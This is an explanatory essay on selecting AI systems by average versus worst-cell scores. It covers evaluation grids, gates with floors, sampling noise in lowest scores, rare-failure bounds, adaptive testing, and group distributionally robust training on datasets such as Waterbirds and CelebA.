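# Choosing AI models and scaffolds by their worst result or by their average

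## What is being chosen, and three rules for choosing

Developers usually have several AI systems to choose from, and they test each one on many tasks before deciding. The most common way to decide is to compare the systems' average scores. The alternative is to compare their worst results, because a good average can hide a total failure on one kind of task or for one group of users. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a test set with 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A example right and every B example wrong is 90% accurate on this test but useless to everyone in group B.

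### Models, scaffolds and systems

A large language model such as Claude or GPT takes in text and produces text. On its own, it answers one prompt and stops. It can write a request to run a program or search the web, but it cannot carry the request out. A *scaffold* is the software that carries out these requests and gives the model tools, a memory and a loop of steps, so that it can act as an agent. Many people call this a "harness" instead. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, though it notes that usage has not settled. The distinction matters to people who train agents but hardly matters when choosing between them, so "scaffold" can cover both.

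Users interact with a *system*, which is one model running in one scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four configurable scaffolds. Their tests included 63 hard command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4. In the scaffold OpenHands, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 31. In PI, a leaner scaffold, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Which of the two models is better for these tasks therefore depends on the scaffold. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) describe a good fit between model and scaffold as signal for someone selecting a system to deploy, and as error for someone ranking the models themselves.

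### From a test suite to a grid of cells

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a suite as a collection of tasks. It gives the example of a customer-support suite, which might cover refunds, cancellations and escalations (cases the agent should hand over to a person). Developers can report one score for the whole suite, or they can sort the tasks by kind and score each kind separately, which gives a row of scores. Each entry in the row is a *cell*, meaning one tested condition with its own score. Stacking the rows for several systems makes a grid.

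Cells can also be hazard categories, languages or groups of users. When each cell is a subset of the test data that shares some attribute, researchers call the cells groups or slices. Barocas and colleagues call reporting each group separately *disaggregated evaluation*. Evaluators can also cross one attribute with another. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) builds its subgroups from every combination of the protected attributes in a dataset. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) crossed six models with four ways of running them on four safety benchmarks, which makes 96 cells.

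This invented grid for a customer-support agent shows the percentage of tasks solved. Every cell covers the same number of tasks.

| System | Refunds | Cancellations | Billing questions | Escalations | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 96 | 94 | 60 | 87 | 60 |
| B | 92 | 90 | 86 | 72 | 85 | 72 |
| C | 80 | 79 | 78 | 79 | 79 | 78 |

### Three rules, three winners

Write s(c) for the score of a system in cell c. The *average rule* picks the system with the highest weighted mean,

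Σ w(c) · s(c), where the weights w(c) add up to 1.

With equal weights system A wins, at 87. *Worst-cell ranking* picks the system whose lowest score is highest. Decision theorists call this maximin, because it maximises the minimum,

min over c of s(c).

System C wins, at 78. A *worst-cell gate* works in two steps. The developer sets a *floor* f(c) for each cell, which is the lowest acceptable score there, and rejects every system that does not satisfy

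s(c) ≥ f(c) for every c.

The developer then uses another rule, usually the average, to choose among the candidates that pass. With a floor of 70 in all four cells, A fails on escalations, and B has a higher average than C, 85 to 79.

The last two rules both attend to weak cells, but they differ in how much average performance they give up. Worst-cell ranking will give up any amount for any gain in the lowest score, however small. In the grid it gives up eight points of average, from A's 87 to C's 79. The gate gives up only as much as it takes to reach the floor, which here is two points, and it gives C no credit for doing better than B on escalations. Worst-cell ranking always selects a system, even if every candidate is dreadful, whereas a gate can reject them all and leave the developer with nothing to deploy. A gate also has a sharp cutoff. A system at 69 is out and a system at 70 is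 in, though with a finite number of test tasks that difference may be sampling noise.

*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), on selecting AI models for a robot with a fixed set of sensors, contains a short proof about when gates help. Suppose the candidate with the top benchmark score fails a gate. Checking the gates first then gives the better result if running an unfit candidate does more harm than the worst mistake the developer might make in ranking the fit ones. If every candidate passes, the gate changes nothing. In the grid, all three systems pass a floor of 60, so A wins on its average.

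### The choice hidden in each rule

Each rule requires something beyond the scores. The average requires weights, and the plain arithmetic mean uses equal ones. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes this mean as the default in well-known collections of language tests such as GLUE and MMLU, and repeats the standing complaint that it adds up scores whose improvements may not be comparable. In the example from Barocas and colleagues, weighting the two groups by size gives 90%, while weighting them equally gives 50% for the same answers.

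Some publishers state their weights openly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of language models made up of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for 25%. One of the nine, a test of office automation, has something like a gate, because a task scores zero if the model violates any guardrail. But that test counts for only 5% of the index, so a model that violated a guardrail in every task would lose at most five points out of a hundred and could still score well overall.

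For a developer building a particular product, the natural weights are the *deployment mix*, the share of real use that falls in each cell. In the invented grid, the system with the best average depends on how much of the traffic is escalations. If the other three cells share the remaining traffic equally, system A is best while escalations are below about 36%, B is best from there to about 60%, and C is best above that. The mix also changes over time. Anthropic (2026) found that personal conversations with its Claude models rose from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

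Worst-cell ranking has no explicit weights, but it is perhaps better described as using the most pessimistic ones. A weighted average can never be lower than its lowest score, and it equals that score when all the weight is on the worst cell. So a system's lowest score is also its average under the least favourable mix. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact to train medical models for the worst mixture of patient groups. Ranking the support agents by their minimum means planning for a day on which every customer of system A needs an escalation.

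The hidden choice in a minimum is where to cut the cells. Split one cell into two parts that hold shares q and 1 − q of its tasks. The old score is then a weighted average of the new ones,

s(c) = q · s₁ + (1 − q) · s₂,

and the lower of s₁ and s₂ cannot be above s(c). A split can therefore lower the observed minimum of a system or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The average does not move, provided the weight divides in the same proportion as the tasks.

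Splitting or merging cells can change the winner. Suppose half the refund tasks involve a foreign currency, and a tester reports them separately. A's 98 becomes 99 and 97, B's 92 becomes 96 and 88, and C's 80 becomes 92 and 68. C's lowest score is now 68, so it loses the worst-cell ranking to B and fails the floor of 70, although no system has behaved differently. Merging cells can instead raise a system's lowest score. If the tester pools billing questions with escalations, A's 94 and 60 become 77, and A clears the floor and wins. Anyone who can redraw the cells can therefore strongly influence the result, which is a reason to settle them before the scores come in.

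Using finer groups also has a benefit, since Barocas and colleagues warn that groups based on a single factor can hide people who do badly because of two factors at once. But the number of groups grows quickly. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of test images, pairs K kinds of object with K visual styles, which gives K² groups, or 64 when K is 8. It proposes replacing accuracy on the worst group with the average accuracy on the three worst. This measure is more stable, but it requires choosing how many groups to count.

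A gate has the same problem with how the cells are cut, and the developer must also choose the floors. With one common floor, the gate picks A from the invented grid if the floor is 60 or lower, B if it is above 60 and up to 72, and C if it is above 72 and up to 78. Any higher floor rejects all three. So a gate with a low floor gives the same result as the average rule, and a gate with the highest floor that any candidate can pass gives the same result as worst-cell ranking. Floors that differ by cell break this pattern. A company that fears wrong payments more than clumsy handovers might require 85 on refunds and 70 elsewhere. B then passes, but C fails even though it has the highest minimum.

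### When the lowest score only marks the hardest test

Worst-cell ranking treats a score of 60 as equally bad in every cell, which is often wrong. The grid below shows the scores Li and colleagues published for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, with each benchmark treated as a cell. The last column gives each scaffold's largest gap, on any one benchmark, behind the best of the four scores on that benchmark.

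| Scaffold | TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | ALE-CLI (professional workflows) | Terminal-Bench 4 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 56.5 | 51.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 51.9 | 40.9 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| PI | 57.6 | 47.7 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| openJiuwen | 62.6 | 50.8 | 7.9 | 1.6 |

The Terminal-Bench score is the lowest in every row, so it alone decides the worst-cell ranking, which DeepSeek Harness leads. DeepSeek Harness solved six of the 63 tasks there, and openJiuwen solved five. A developer who chose DeepSeek Harness for that one extra task would give up about ten points on each of the other two benchmarks. Li and colleagues decline to merge the three results into one score because two of the benchmarks give partial credit and Terminal-Bench does not. Taking a minimum requires comparable scales just as much as averaging does, though the requirement is easier to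 miss.

The extreme case is a cell that no system can pass. Anthropic's engineers note that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is usually broken. If a cell were full of such tasks, every system's lowest score would be zero, so they would all tie in a worst-cell ranking and a gate would reject them all.

Konti and colleagues describe the same difficulty in hospital data, where patients have had different tests. Some patients' recorded tests contain little information about the outcome, so a method that concentrates on the group with the largest error may focus on people whom no model could predict well. They therefore compare each group's error with the lowest error achievable for that group. They estimate this minimum from the training data, then lower the estimate slightly to allow for uncertainty, because setting it too high would hide room for improvement.

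The remedy replaces s(c) with the shortfall r(c) − s(c), where r(c) is a reference score for the cell, and picks the system whose largest shortfall is smallest. Subtracting a reference shifts every system's average by the same amount, so it doesn't change which system the average rule picks, but it can change which one the worst-cell rule picks. If the reference in each cell is the best score among the four scaffolds, openJiuwen wins easily in the DeepSeek grid. In the invented grid, the same rule picks B, which never trails the best system by more than 8 points, while A trails by 19 on escalations and C by 18 on refunds.

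Agarwal and Zhang (2022) worked out the theory behind this in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, where they call the shortfall "regret". They also give an example that counts against it. Three candidates have errors of 0, 0.5 and slightly over 0.5 in one condition, and of 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in another. The third candidate looks like the sensible choice, and the raw worst case selects it, but regret selects the second. This is because the first candidate sets the reference in the condition where it is perfect, although nobody would deploy a candidate that is hopeless in the other. Without the first candidate on the list, regret also selects the third. A reference taken from the best candidate in each cell is therefore only as sensible as the list of candidates.

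A developer can avoid this by comparing with one fixed system, such as the one already in service, or by setting a floor for each cell based on what users need there. The model-analysis tools of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, support both. A "value threshold" sets a fixed lower bound on a metric, a "change threshold" limits how far the candidate may fall behind a baseline model, and the output file lists failures by slice. Developers can also apply both thresholds at once, and there is a good case for doing so in weak cells. If the baseline solves 40% of escalations, every successor that also solves 40% will pass the change threshold, and only a fixed floor above 40% would reject them.

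## How noise distorts the lowest score

A developer who sets a floor wants to know how often a system would succeed in a cell over the long run, but a test shows only how often it succeeded in a few dozen attempts. The resulting sampling error matters more for a lowest score than for an average, because averaging partly cancels the errors, while taking the minimum tends to select the cell with the unluckiest one.

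### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a system's true pass rate in one cell is p, and a tester runs n independent episodes there (an episode is one attempt at one task). The typical error of the measured rate is its standard error,

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At a true rate of 90% and 50 episodes, the standard error of the measured rate is 4.2 percentage points. The measured rate in this one cell is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repeated tests.

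Now suppose there are K cells, all with the same true rate. One of the K measured rates has to be the lowest, and it usually comes from a cell where the system was unlucky. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected lowest score is roughly

p − a(K) · √(p(1 − p) / n),

where a(K) is the average size of the largest of K random errors, counted in standard errors. It is 0.56 for two cells, 1.03 for four, 1.63 for twelve and 2.51 for a hundred. So the bias grows slowly with the number of cells, and running four times as many episodes in each cell halves it.

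A tester can't simply add the bias back, because its size depends on how close together the unknown true rates are. If one cell is far worse than the others, it will almost always come out lowest, and the lowest score will have little bias. The bias is largest when all the cells are equally good. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018) note in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* that no unbiased estimator of a lowest mean exists.

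Noise can make a worst-cell ranking favor the system with the lower true worst-cell rate. In one example, two systems are each tested on twelve cells with 50 episodes per cell. The even system has a true rate of 90% in every cell. The lopsided system has a true rate of 98% in eleven cells and 85% in the twelfth. The even system has the better worst cell, but its expected lowest score is about 83%, compared with 85% for the lopsided system. The lopsided system ranks higher in about 60% of such tests and ties in another 12%.

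### A gate with twelve cells

Suppose the even system must pass a gate with a floor of 80%, which requires at least 40 successes out of 50 in every cell. The formula gives an expected lowest score of 90 − 1.63 × 4.24, or 83.1%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which counts whole successes instead of assuming a bell curve, gives 82.7%.

The chance that a cell with a true rate of 90% yields 39 successes or fewer is only 0.94%. But the system has to avoid this twelve times, and

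1 − (1 − 0.0094)¹² ≈ 0.107.

The gate therefore has about an 11% chance of wrongly rejecting a system whose true success rates are all ten points above their floors. It can also pass a cell whose true rate is too low. A cell with a true rate of 70% reaches 40 successes about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 75% does so about 26% of the time.

The average over all 600 episodes is much steadier than the lowest score. It has no bias and a standard error of 1.2 points, while the lowest score is seven points too low and has a standard deviation of 2.9 points from test to test. A four-point drop in the average between two tests would be fairly good evidence of a real change, but the lowest score typically differs by about that much between two tests of the same system.

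These figures assume independent episodes, but real test data often contain less information than the number of episodes suggests. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues reanalysed a speech recognition test with 4,282 audio snippets from only 105 speakers. The confidence intervals became substantially wider when they averaged each speaker's snippets first. Similarly, ten tasks run five times each provide less information than fifty different tasks. An agent's results also vary between runs of the same task. Errors by an automated grader are a separate problem that more episodes do not fix.

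### More cells and more candidates

In the next table, the true rate stays at 90%, the floor at 80% and the number of episodes at 50 per cell, and only the number of cells changes.

| Cells | Expected lowest score | Chance of false rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 85.5% | 3.7% |
| 12 | 82.7% | 11% |
| 50 | 79.5% | 37% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 61% |

The distortion is even worse when the total number of episodes is fixed, because adding cells leaves fewer episodes in each. Splitting the same 600 episodes into 24 cells of 25 lowers the expected lowest score to 77%, and the gate rejects the system 56% of the time even though it is sound. Finer cells can reveal a failure that a coarse cell hides, but without more testing they also produce many false failures.

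Testing more candidates also raises the chance that one passes the gate by luck. If a developer tries ten variants that each have one cell at 70% and eleven at 90%, the chance that at least one passes is about 52%. A team that keeps adjusting its scaffold until it passes may therefore not have fixed anything.

In worst-cell ranking, taking each candidate's minimum pushes scores down, while picking the winner pushes them up. If five copies of the even system compete, the winner's lowest score averages 85.7%, above the 82.7% average for any one copy but below the true 90%. On a fresh test, the winner's lowest score would average 82.7%.

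### Gaps between groups look too wide

The same bias affects measures of how unequally a system performs. In the twelve-cell test of the even system, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 14 points, although the true gap is zero. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six such measures, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups. They divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 groups and found that every measure overstated the true differences, by more as the groups became smaller and more numerous. A developer could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age groups only because the data contain more languages than age groups.

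According to Lum and colleagues, the expected variance of the measured group scores is exactly the true variance between groups plus the average squared standard error, so an analyst can estimate this added error and subtract it. A confidence interval is harder to get because the bootstrap, a common method, adds noise of its own when it draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the measure each time. The analyst has to subtract both this noise and the sampling noise already in the observed scores.

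For 100 groups of 50 people with an identical true accuracy of 80%, nominal 95% intervals with only the first correction never contained the true variance of zero. With both corrections, 99.7% of the intervals did. Lum and colleagues also trained a model to predict income from US census records. The uncorrected intervals indicated that how often the model recognised high earners differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

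### When failures are rare

Floors for dangerous failures are usually much higher than 80%, and a test may then record no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to studying the side effects of treatments, recommends the rule for samples above 30 and also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects.

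Fifty clean episodes are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. To support a success rate of at least 99% in one cell, a tester needs 299 clean episodes, and twelve such cells need 3,588. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often agents cause damage, plans for a few hundred runs per cell to support a damage rate below 1%. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing control policies learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 clean episodes support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. If one episode fails, the number needed rises to 77.

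A clean result is weaker evidence when the failure would be rare even in a bad system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares pairs of hypotheses in which one harm rate is half the other. If a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, that result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. A test of this size can therefore support a gate for common harms, but for rare ones a clean result barely changes what the developer knows.

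The n in 3/n must also count independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. One result came from repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks the model had attempted 30 times each. A published 0% with no denominator is even less useful, because it may be a small positive number rounded down.

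### Who bears the doubt

A developer can gate on a confidence bound instead of the raw score. A 95% lower bound is calculated to exceed the true rate in at most 5% of tests, and a 95% upper bound to fall below it in at most 5%. Uncertainty counts against the candidate if the gate requires every lower bound to reach the floor, and in its favour if only the upper bounds must do so. Exact binomial calculations for the twelve-cell example show that the difference between these rules is very large with 50 episodes per cell.

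| What must reach 80% in every cell | Successes needed out of 50 | Rejects the sound system | Passes a cell whose true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 40 | 11% | 8% |
| 95% lower bound | 45 | 99.7% | 0.1% |
| 95% upper bound | 35 | under 0.1% | 57% |
| Upper bound, corrected for 12 cells | 32 | under 0.1% | 86% |

With so little data, the lower-bound gate rejects practically every system and the upper-bound gate catches few bad ones. Only more testing really solves this. With 200 episodes per cell, or 2,400 in all, the sound system passes the lower-bound gate nearly nine times in ten. A developer who can't run that many has to decide whether it is worse to reject a good system or accept a bad one. If failure in a cell means a dangerous action, I expect most developers would require evidence that the candidate is good enough. But a 99.7% chance of rejecting a good system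 is unreasonable when failure means a clumsy reply.

When the floor lies between the two bounds, the developer can also treat the cell as undecided and test it further. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions* (2026) similarly reports unresolved cases alongside wrong decisions when comparing agents. Further testing delays the decision, and the developer still needs a rule for cells that remain undecided when the budget runs out.

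The last row of the table uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of cells. Auditors of clinical AI use it too, for example in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026). A gate on upper bounds needs the correction because any of the twelve sound cells could trigger a false rejection. A gate on lower bounds does not need it for a single candidate, because a system with a bad cell can pass only if that cell's bound is too high, which happens in at most 5% of tests however many other cells there are. With many candidates, the risk of passing a bad one grows, so the developer needs to correct for the number of candidates.

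*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) makes a related distinction between certifying that a group is well served and flagging a group that may not be. It treats false flags as less serious than false certifications, so it limits only the expected share of flags that are false, to 10% in one example. This is reasonable for an audit in which a flag leads to further investigation, but less suitable for a gate, because one false flag is enough to reject the whole system.

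### Borrowing strength from other cells

The simplest way to deal with small cells is to leave them out. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, lets users do this by setting a minimum group size. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalise already marginalised groups. Leaving out small cells also defeats the purpose of a worst-cell rule, because testers then don't check the cells they know least about.

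Herlihy and colleagues keep the small groups and use data from related ones to make their scores less noisy. They divided a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients by race, age and gender into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 members. Only six patients were Hispanic women over 80. They then used a regression to predict each group's score from its race, age and gender, a few medical facts such as earlier hospital visits, and a separate term for the group itself. A penalty kept these contributions small. With no penalty the method returns the raw scores, and with a very heavy one it gives every group the same score. They chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each setting on data held back from the fit.

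The estimates were much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Their confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older and simpler methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, were nearly as accurate, but Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them. A gate based on confidence bounds would need those intervals.

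All these methods pull extreme scores towards the middle, which is a mixed blessing for a gate. Suppose the true rates of cells usually vary around 90% with a standard deviation of 4 points. Empirical Bayes then multiplies each cell's distance from 90% by

4² / (4² + 4.24²) ≈ 0.47.

The formula raises a cell measured at 78% to 84%, which probably prevents a false rejection. But it also raises a cell measured at 70% to 80.6%, so that cell passes too. The gate is meant to catch disastrous cells, which the formula assumes are rare.

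In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated trials of a drug that worked for everyone except one subgroup. Each trial had 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. Raw estimates ranked the unaffected subgroup last in 51% of trials. Shrinkage, which pulls subgroup estimates toward the overall result, raised that to between 63% and 67%, but it also made the drug look better than it was in that subgroup. The 95% intervals for the subgroup contained the true effect in only 73% to 93% of trials, depending on the shrinkage method, compared with 95% for the raw estimates. Shrinkage is therefore better at finding the weakest cell than at measuring how weak it is. A developer might use it to decide where to test further, but not to clear a cell that scored below its floor.

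Borrowing also requires some overlap among the tester's runs. Hardy and colleagues warn that a statistical model can produce an estimate for a poorly tested combination even when the data don't support it. If one model ran only in one scaffold and a second model ran only in another, and no other runs connect the two, no regression can separate the models' effects from the scaffolds' effects.

### Retesting the low cells

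A remedy that takes fewer episodes is to run another 50 on every cell that misses the floor and judge the cell on those results alone. The new score is unbiased because the tester chose the cell before running the new episodes. For the sound system in the twelve-cell example, the chance of false rejection falls from 11% to 0.1%, and retesting adds about six episodes on average. But bad cells also get a second chance, so a cell with a true rate of 70% now passes 15% of the time instead of 8%.

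A stricter retest removes most of this drawback. If the retest requires 42 successes out of 50 instead of 40, the gate rejects the sound system 0.6% of the time and passes the 70% cell just under 10% of the time. This seems to me the best tradeoff among the simple remedies, but it works only if the developer fixes the number of retests in advance, because almost any cell will eventually pass if it is retested enough times.

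### Testing where it matters most

A tester can go further and choose each new episode based on the results so far. Kaufmann and colleagues calculated the minimum testing any such method needs to decide whether a system's lowest true rate is above or below a floor. To reject a bad system, the tester can in principle concentrate on its worst cell, but to pass a good one, the tester must establish that every cell is above the floor. With a floor of 80% and an error rate of at most 5%, their formula gives a minimum average of about 94 episodes to reject a system with one cell at 70%, and about 870 to pass the even system with twelve cells at 90%.

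The tester doesn't know beforehand which case applies. Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy Sampling, which always assumes that some cell is below the floor. It draws a plausible set of true rates under that assumption, runs an episode in the cell with the lowest drawn rate, and repeats. They prove that the number of episodes it needs approaches the minimum in both cases as the permitted error rate shrinks towards zero, though it needs noticeably more at ordinary error rates. The tester also has to use confidence bounds designed for repeated looks at the data, because stopping as soon as an ordinary 95% bound clears the floor would produce too many errors.

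Worst-cell ranking is a harder problem, because the tester has to compare the lowest cells of several systems. Wang and Scarlett (2021), in *Max-Min Grouped Bandits*, study it as a "bandit" problem, the standard name for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. In their terms each cell is an arm, each system is a group of arms, and the aim is to find the group whose worst arm is best. Their method tests all the remaining cells in rounds. It drops a cell once confidence bounds show that it isn't the worst in its system, and drops a system once its worst cell is clearly below another system's. The number of episodes needed is at most proportional to

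Σ 1 / Δ(c)²,

apart from a logarithmic factor, with the sum running over all cells of all systems. Here Δ(c) is the largest of three gaps: between the cell and the worst cell of its own system, between that worst cell and the winning system's worst cell, and between the worst cells of the winner and the runner-up.

In the invented grid of customer-support agents, C wins with a lowest score of 78 and B comes second with 72. C's four cells and B's escalations cell account for about 90% of the total episodes needed. System A's refunds cell, at 98, is 38 points above A's worst cell, so it needs only a handful of episodes. Each of C's cells has a gap of only 6 points, the difference between C's lowest score and B's, and needs about 40 times as many.

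Finding each system's worst cell separately and then comparing them wastes episodes, because it may take thousands to decide which of two very low-scoring cells is worse when either would eliminate the system. In simulations with 100 arms and 10 groups, Wang and Scarlett found that this approach needed considerably more samples than theirs. They also proved a lower bound on the samples any method needs. It nearly matches their upper bound when groups are small and overlap little, but the two bounds can differ widely in other cases.

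Halving the difference between the two best systems' worst cells can quadruple the testing needed to tell them apart, because the testing required grows with the inverse square of the gaps. No amount of testing can break an exact tie. Wang and Scarlett suggest accepting any system whose worst cell is within a set tolerance of the best system's worst cell. With a tolerance of five points, a developer would stop trying to separate worst cells at 78% and 77%, and could choose between the two systems by their averages.

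## Training image classifiers for their worst group

A developer who trains models, rather than just choosing between finished ones, can apply a worst-cell rule earlier by training each model to do well on its worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tried this on two image tasks and one language task in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and their datasets are still the usual tests of the idea.

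### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. The background is a *spurious correlation*, meaning a cue that predicts the label for most of the training data but doesn't determine what the correct label is.

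Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) lists another 184 that show a landbird on water. A classifier that used only the background would get all 240 wrong and still be 95% accurate. One that got only the 56 waterbirds on land wrong would be 98.8% accurate.

The second dataset, CelebA, consists of celebrity portraits, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair. Here the misleading cue is gender, because blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or less than 1%. In the language task, MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never" or "nothing", so a model can do well by looking for those words. In all three datasets, each combination of label and cue is a group.

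### From the average loss to the largest group loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Let L(g, θ) be the average loss in group g, and p(g) the group's share of the training data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples:

min over θ of Σ p(g) · L(g, θ).

For waterbirds on land, p(g) is 0.012, so even a large loss in that group adds little to the total.

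*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) replaces the known shares with a set of possible ones and trains for the least favourable. In *group DRO*, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups, with weights q(g) that add up to 1:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q(g) · L(g, θ).

As with scores, the least favourable mixture puts all the weight on the worst group, so the objective is the same as

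min over θ of max over g of L(g, θ).

Training for the worst group is worst-cell ranking with losses instead of scores. It selects from every model that training could produce, whereas a developer choosing a system has only a short list.

A simpler alternative is to give rare groups a larger fixed weight. If the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as group DRO, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points in which the best compromise has a worst loss of 0.6. Every fixed weighting selects a model specialized in one point, with a loss of 1.0 on the other. In practice, weighting groups by the inverse of their size worked nearly as well as group DRO on the image datasets. On MultiNLI, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below the 66.4% from ordinary training.

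### How the weights move during training

Group DRO starts with equal weights and updates them along with the model. At each step, the algorithm picks a group at random, draws an example from it and calculates the loss ℓ. It then multiplies that group's weight by

exp(η · ℓ),

where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Finally it adjusts the model to reduce the loss on this example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain weight and have more influence on the model, until their losses fall.

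The group weights change gradually. With a step size of 0.01, a group whose loss stays 0.9 above another's doubles its weight relative to that group after about 77 updates of each. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their own algorithm converges for convex losses, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. It takes about as long as ordinary training. Every training example must have a group label, but the finished model can make predictions without one.

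### Why a perfect fit defeats the method

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, on the two image datasets and trained the language model BERT on MultiNLI. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The Waterbirds averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Setting | Dataset | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
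|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Standard regularization | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard regularization | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong regularization | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Strong regularization | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
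| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, though it helped on Waterbirds. These networks are large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly, including the rare groups. When every group's training loss is close to zero, so are the average and the maximum, and a model that minimizes one also minimizes the other. The errors on rare groups appear only on new images, because a network can memorize the 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognize other waterbirds on land.

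The remedy is regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large parameter values from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. In other runs they stopped training early, after one pass through the images or three through the sentences. The network then has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group of training images was 35.7% with ordinary training and 97.5% with group DRO. Without group DRO, regularization lowered worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

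Even a regularized model memorizes small groups more easily than large ones. On Waterbirds, such a model's accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, the model makes more errors in the larger groups.

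With each method tuned separately, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy fell by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points, respectively. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on how common each group is in deployment. If blond men are the worst group for both CelebA models, the group DRO model has the better average once they make up more than about 5% of the portraits, roughly six times their share in training. Below that share, a developer who chooses it accepts a lower average in return for protection against a change in the mix of groups, or for more equal treatment.

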